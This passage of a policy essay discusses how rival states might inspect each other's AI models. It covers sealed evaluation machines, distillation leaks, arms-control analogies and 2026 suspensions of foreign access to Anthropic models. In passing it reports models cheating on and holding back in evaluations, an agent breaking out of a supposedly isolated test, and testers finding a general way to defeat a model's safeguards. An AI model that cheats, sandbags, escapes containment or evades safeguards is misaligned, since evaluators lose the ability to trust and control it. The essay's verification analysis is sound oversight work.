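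Scores alone would not answer all of B's questions. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating, and a table of scores would not show the difference. The sealed machine could also run a second model that reads the transcripts and counts suspected cheating and signs of holding back. Reporting three counts for each network instead of one would raise the total to about 1,240 bits. B could use one of its own models as the second model, which it would not risk on a machine that A controls. The second model might miss things, so B would probably also want its experts to read a small random sample of the transcripts on site.

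These measures depend on secure hardware. In the June 2025 version of their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, Scher and Thiergart judged that such evaluations were nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but that existing chips might not be secure enough. The later assessments by the UN board's scientists and by Shih and colleagues, described earlier, do not suggest that anyone has solved the hardware problem. Attestation also poses a political problem. It usually relies on secret keys that the manufacturer built into the chip, and a Chinese inspector may not want to trust an American manufacturer.

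The tests have also become harder to fit into the scheme. A basic test needs only questions and a way to check the answers. Testing an agent that attacks networks requires putting those networks inside the sealed machine too, with software that keeps the agent from getting out. The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated, so two governments would want to examine the containment software very carefully. I expect a score-only test of questions and short programming problems to be practical well before one of hacking.

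### A promise not to train

A could require B to sign an undertaking not to train any model on the evaluation's outputs. This takes no evidence away from B, so it is worth including even if it deters only a little. Developers already put similar bans in their terms of use, with mixed results. According to the legal and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party services that disguised where requests came from. B wouldn't need a disguise in an inspection, because it would receive the outputs legitimately and any breach would happen later, on its own machines.

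A would have three ways to notice that B had trained on its model. It could watch for a sudden improvement in B's models at the skill B had tested, but models improve for many reasons, and even B's developers would have to train a model twice to identify the cause. It could demand B's training records, but that would mean inspecting B's data centres, a far greater intrusion than the one B had asked for. Or it could look for its marks in B's models. If Ma and colleagues' results hold for large models, this takes about 20 questions, which A could ask any model B sells without permission. A could question a military model only if the agreement gave it the right to.

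B might also train an unreleased model on the transcripts and use that model to write training data for the one it sells. Nobody appears to have tested whether a mark like this survives the second round of training. A is therefore far from certain to catch a breach, and the penalty has to be larger to compensate. If A would notice one breach in four, B has a reason to comply only if the penalty is more than four times what B gains from training.

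The agreement could penalize B by barring it for a few years from taking transcripts home. The tests would continue, but B's experts would read the transcripts on A's premises or receive only the scores. A might hesitate to impose a penalty that ended all inspections, because that would also end the checks that made the agreement worth signing.

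## Why owners refuse deeper inspection

A can't be sure of catching B if B trains on inspection transcripts, so A may decide to show B's inspectors no more than a customer sees. The case for refusing has four premises:

1. Deeper access transfers more capability to the inspecting state.
2. The transfer matters strategically.
3. No available measure prevents it.
4. The owner gains less from verification than it loses.

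Governments were reasoning this way about weapons long before there were AI models to inspect.

### Inspection in arms control

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, although both sides would save money by doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states hold back because an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating also reveals information that would help an opponent in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they point out that a state could dispel that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

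They set this out in a mathematical model. Call the state that might cheat A and the state that monitors it B (the paper has the letters the other way round). The numbers here are invented. In each period the two states divide something worth 1, and they value each later period at 90% of the one before, so lasting peace is worth 10 in total. An arms race would leave B with 7 and A with 1, and waste the other 2. A can cheat by investing secretly in a new weapon. This costs 0.05 per period and has a 10% chance of success in each, and success would raise the value of A's position to 7. If B has a chance τ of detecting the investment within a period, A will keep to the deal if

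0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.1 × (7 − 1) − 0.05

The left side is what A expects to lose by cheating. The deal saves 2, which B can offer A as a reward, and A forfeits the reward if B detects the investment or the weapon appears. The right side is what A expects to gain from the weapon, minus its cost. The inequality holds if τ is at least 19%. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement and show that monitoring never has to be perfect.

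The security requirement limits how much B can gain from inspecting. What B learns could make an arms race worth more than 7 to it, and B might then break the deal. With these numbers, the deal holds only if a race is worth no more than about 8.5 to B after the inspection. A leak also makes the transparency requirement harder to meet. If it raises the value of a race to 8 for B and lowers it to 0.5 for A, B needs a 33% chance of detecting a new weapon, because the deal now saves less and A has more to gain from building one. If no inspection can meet both requirements, the two states can't make a deal.

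Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, and for sites that hold other secrets. They give warships as an easy case and cyber weapons as a hard one. A language model has nearly all the features of a hard case, and B wants to examine the very thing A most wants to keep. Their model also doesn't capture that B could benefit from a better AI model every day while keeping to the agreement, whereas knowing the layout of an enemy's missile base is useful mainly if relations break down.

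Their historical cases suggest that owners also refuse for reasons unrelated to copying. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who investigated the programmes would also have learned how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites where this was a risk, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of weapons that no longer existed. B could make the same mistake if A refused to open its model. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. A developer that has exaggerated its model's abilities would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

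Two sides can get past a refusal of inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but later realised that it could not accept them itself. It then proposed inspecting a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their military objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. The agreement depended on both the narrower inspection and the Soviet leaders' lower estimate of what they stood to lose.

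Coe and Vaynman's evidence is better for some of these cases than for others, since few internal Soviet discussions are available. They say that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but how much of that arming resulted from fear of inspection is still a matter of judgement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman also argues that uncertainty after domestic political change, such as a new leader, sometimes leads states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

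### Two agreements without inspectors

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from small earthquakes without visiting the site. The United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union, which suspected espionage, had offered two or three. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. An AI agreement limited to what outsiders can check, such as models sold to the public, would likewise leave each side free to keep developing unreleased models.

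In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons. American officials said the inspections would be unlikely to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Their argument closely resembles the one against inspecting AI models, because the inspectors would have visited private companies that make legitimate products with equipment that could also make weapons. But commercial secrets don't always prevent inspection. The treaty banning chemical weapons, in force since 1997, sends inspectors into private chemical plants under rules that let companies shield sensitive information.

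### What an inspection adds to what a rival can already get

Deeper access usually does transfer more, although its depth is only a rough guide to the loss.

More importantly, the premise counts everything B sees, when A loses only what B could not have got another way. If Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are right, Alibaba collected about as many exchanges from Claude in four and a half hours as an average evaluation involves. Even 300 attempts at each of fifty practice networks would equal little more than a day of that traffic.

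This objection is strong for subjects on which a public model answers freely. It is weak for subjects on which the model refuses, because B can't easily buy those answers, and inspectors testing hacking ability ask for them. It is also weak if the inspectors receive full traces, which the leading American companies no longer show to customers.

| Status of A's model | What B can get without an inspection | What an inspection adds | B's reason to inspect |
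|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | The whole model | Nothing, for that version | Weak, since B can test it at home |
| On public sale | Answers, bought directly or through resellers | Traces, and answers on refused subjects | Moderate |
| Open only to chosen partners | Little, unless B steals access | Nearly everything the inspectors take home | Strong |
| Used only inside the company | Nothing, unless B steals it | Everything the inspectors take home | Strongest, since nobody outside knows what it can do |

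The argument against deeper inspection fails for models whose weights are already published. It is strongest for unreleased models, which are also the ones a rival state most needs to check, because their abilities could surprise it.

The added leak from an unreleased model also depends on A's plans. If A intends to sell the model a month later, B gets most of the answers about a month early. If A plans to keep the model for its own research or armed forces, B gets answers that no other outsider will have. An owner could therefore reasonably allow deeper inspection of a model shortly before its release but refuse it for a model it will never sell.

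### When the transfer matters

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) separates several dangers that owners often treat as one. Joint work on AI safety could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than the owner, reveal national secrets in weapons-related tests, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. A state that leads in AI, or believes it does, has the most reason to worry about helping its rival catch up.

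B can save at most about the few months by which it trails, so the loss depends on what B could do with the skill in that time. B could probably do very little with a better writing assistant, but it could do a lot with better hacking skills, because A would be defending its networks against attacks it hadn't prepared for.

A hacking evaluation can also give B a working attack, which needs no further training to use. If B's practice networks run real commercial software and A's model finds a previously unknown flaw in it, B could use the attack in the transcript the same day against anyone who runs that software. A and B can avoid most of this risk by building the practice networks from software written for the test, with flaws planted in it, though the results would then be weaker evidence about real networks.

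The strategic premise for refusing deeper inspection is sound when a leading state has an unreleased model with military uses, but it is much weaker when two states have similar models or when the evaluation tests ordinary skills.

### Whether protective measures are good enough

Nothing can fully prevent the transfer if an inspection lets text out, because the defences against distillation only reduce its value. But A only needs to make the leak smaller than the benefit of the agreement, and releasing scores alone would do this if both sides trusted the machine.

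States have solved a similar trust problem before. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country may examine the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying its own aircraft. A and B would need an equivalent right to examine the computer that runs the tests. This is harder, because a processor has billions of parts and an expert can't check it in an afternoon, as they could a camera.

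In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what happens inside each other's data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe combines special verification hardware, installed in the data centres, with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without revealing the inputs. They assume that states will use AI for secret military and intelligence work, so the scheme is meant to work even when the owner has a lot to hide. Their timetable is a forecast, and no pair of rival states has built such a data centre.

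They are less hopeful about agreements in which one state gives another knowledge. They expect better technology to help only a little with these, because the recipient can't convincingly show that it won't misuse what it receives. B's inspectors would receive such knowledge whenever they took transcripts home. A should therefore put more effort into keeping the text inside the machine than into checking what B does with it.

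Shih and colleagues group verification methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and call the three approaches complementary. If so, A doesn't need a single measure that is sufficient alone.

For now, the premise holds for the most demanding tests, in which an agent attacks realistic networks, but not for small sets of questions scored by a program. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are among the more suitable areas for rivals to work on together. This work needn't expose either side's best models, since researchers can develop and attack a test machine using a model with published weights. American and Soviet scientists did something comparable in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when they measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit that work with helping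 to advance arms control agreements.

### What the owner gets in return

Nobody has measured either of the two quantities that the last premise compares. The gain to A from letting B inspect A's models is mostly indirect. B becomes willing to sign or keep an agreement that restrains both of them, and B lets A inspect B's own models in exchange.

The exchange is worth less to Washington if Chinese companies publish their weights, because Washington can already test those models without asking. Washington would then give up more than it received, unless Beijing offered access to models that Chinese companies or the state had kept private.

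An inspection agreement could be worth a great deal if it prevented a harm that crosses borders. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American computers, or the reverse, the victim would have gained from earlier inspections even if they had reduced its lead. A government that considers such accidents likely may accept a sizeable leak of capabilities, while one that considers them unlikely will put this benefit near zero. Much of the disagreement over inspection is probably about this risk, and measuring distillation more precisely would not settle that part.

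The premise also wrongly compares the benefit of an agreement with the loss from the deepest access imaginable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B needs only enough monitoring to deter cheating, so A should compare the agreement's benefit with the leak from the least revealing inspection that achieves this. For the claim that a new model is no better at hacking than the last one, that inspection might be a few hundred rollouts with only the scores released. For the claim that a model can't carry out some attack at all, even the deepest access might not be enough, and A would be right to refuse, because it would give up its secrets without settling the question.

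### How access works in 2026

The clearest case of a government cutting off foreign access to an AI model came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The case did not involve a rival's inspectors or distillation. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the version for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted for approved organisations. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

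The letter does not appear to be public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the abilities shown in the evidence were widely available from other companies' models, which is the added-leak objection applied to misuse instead of copying.

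Anthropic mentions no exemption for foreign evaluators, and an order covering "any foreign national" would include them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. On 9 June its head of safeguard testing, Xander Davies, wrote that his team had made substantial progress towards a general method of defeating them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a belief that this had prompted the order, but Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites later reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the US government. It is not publicly known whether AISI kept any access during the suspension. The US government first let about 100 American organisations back into Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable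 5* (2026).

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

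Distillation is a poor explanation for this, because Britain is an ally and has no major AI developer that could use the answers to build a competing model. The official's stated reason, protecting American systems first, concerns what a user could do with the model immediately. British officials also suspected a protectionist motive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Owners evidently have reasons for refusing that would remain even if the copying problem were solved.

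The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The table shows the terms evaluators had by then. Its first row comes from Gold (2026), *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, and its second from the British reports.

| Evaluator | What it can test | Terms |
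|---|---|---|
| US government | New models with advanced hacking abilities, up to 30 days before other partners | Voluntary, at the request of a presidential order |
| UK AISI | Leading models, often before release, including GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary agreements with the developers |
| METR | Internal models of four American companies, with raw traces, in a 2026 pilot | Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish |
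| A rival government | Published weights, and whatever companies will sell it | No agreement |

The owner or its government can withdraw access from any evaluator in the table. Narayan acknowledged this after Britain regained its access, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. An ally can tolerate an interruption of a few weeks. A rival that lost access without warning would have to decide whether the owner was protecting its secrets or had started to cheat, so the two would need to agree in advance when the owner may suspend inspections and for how long.
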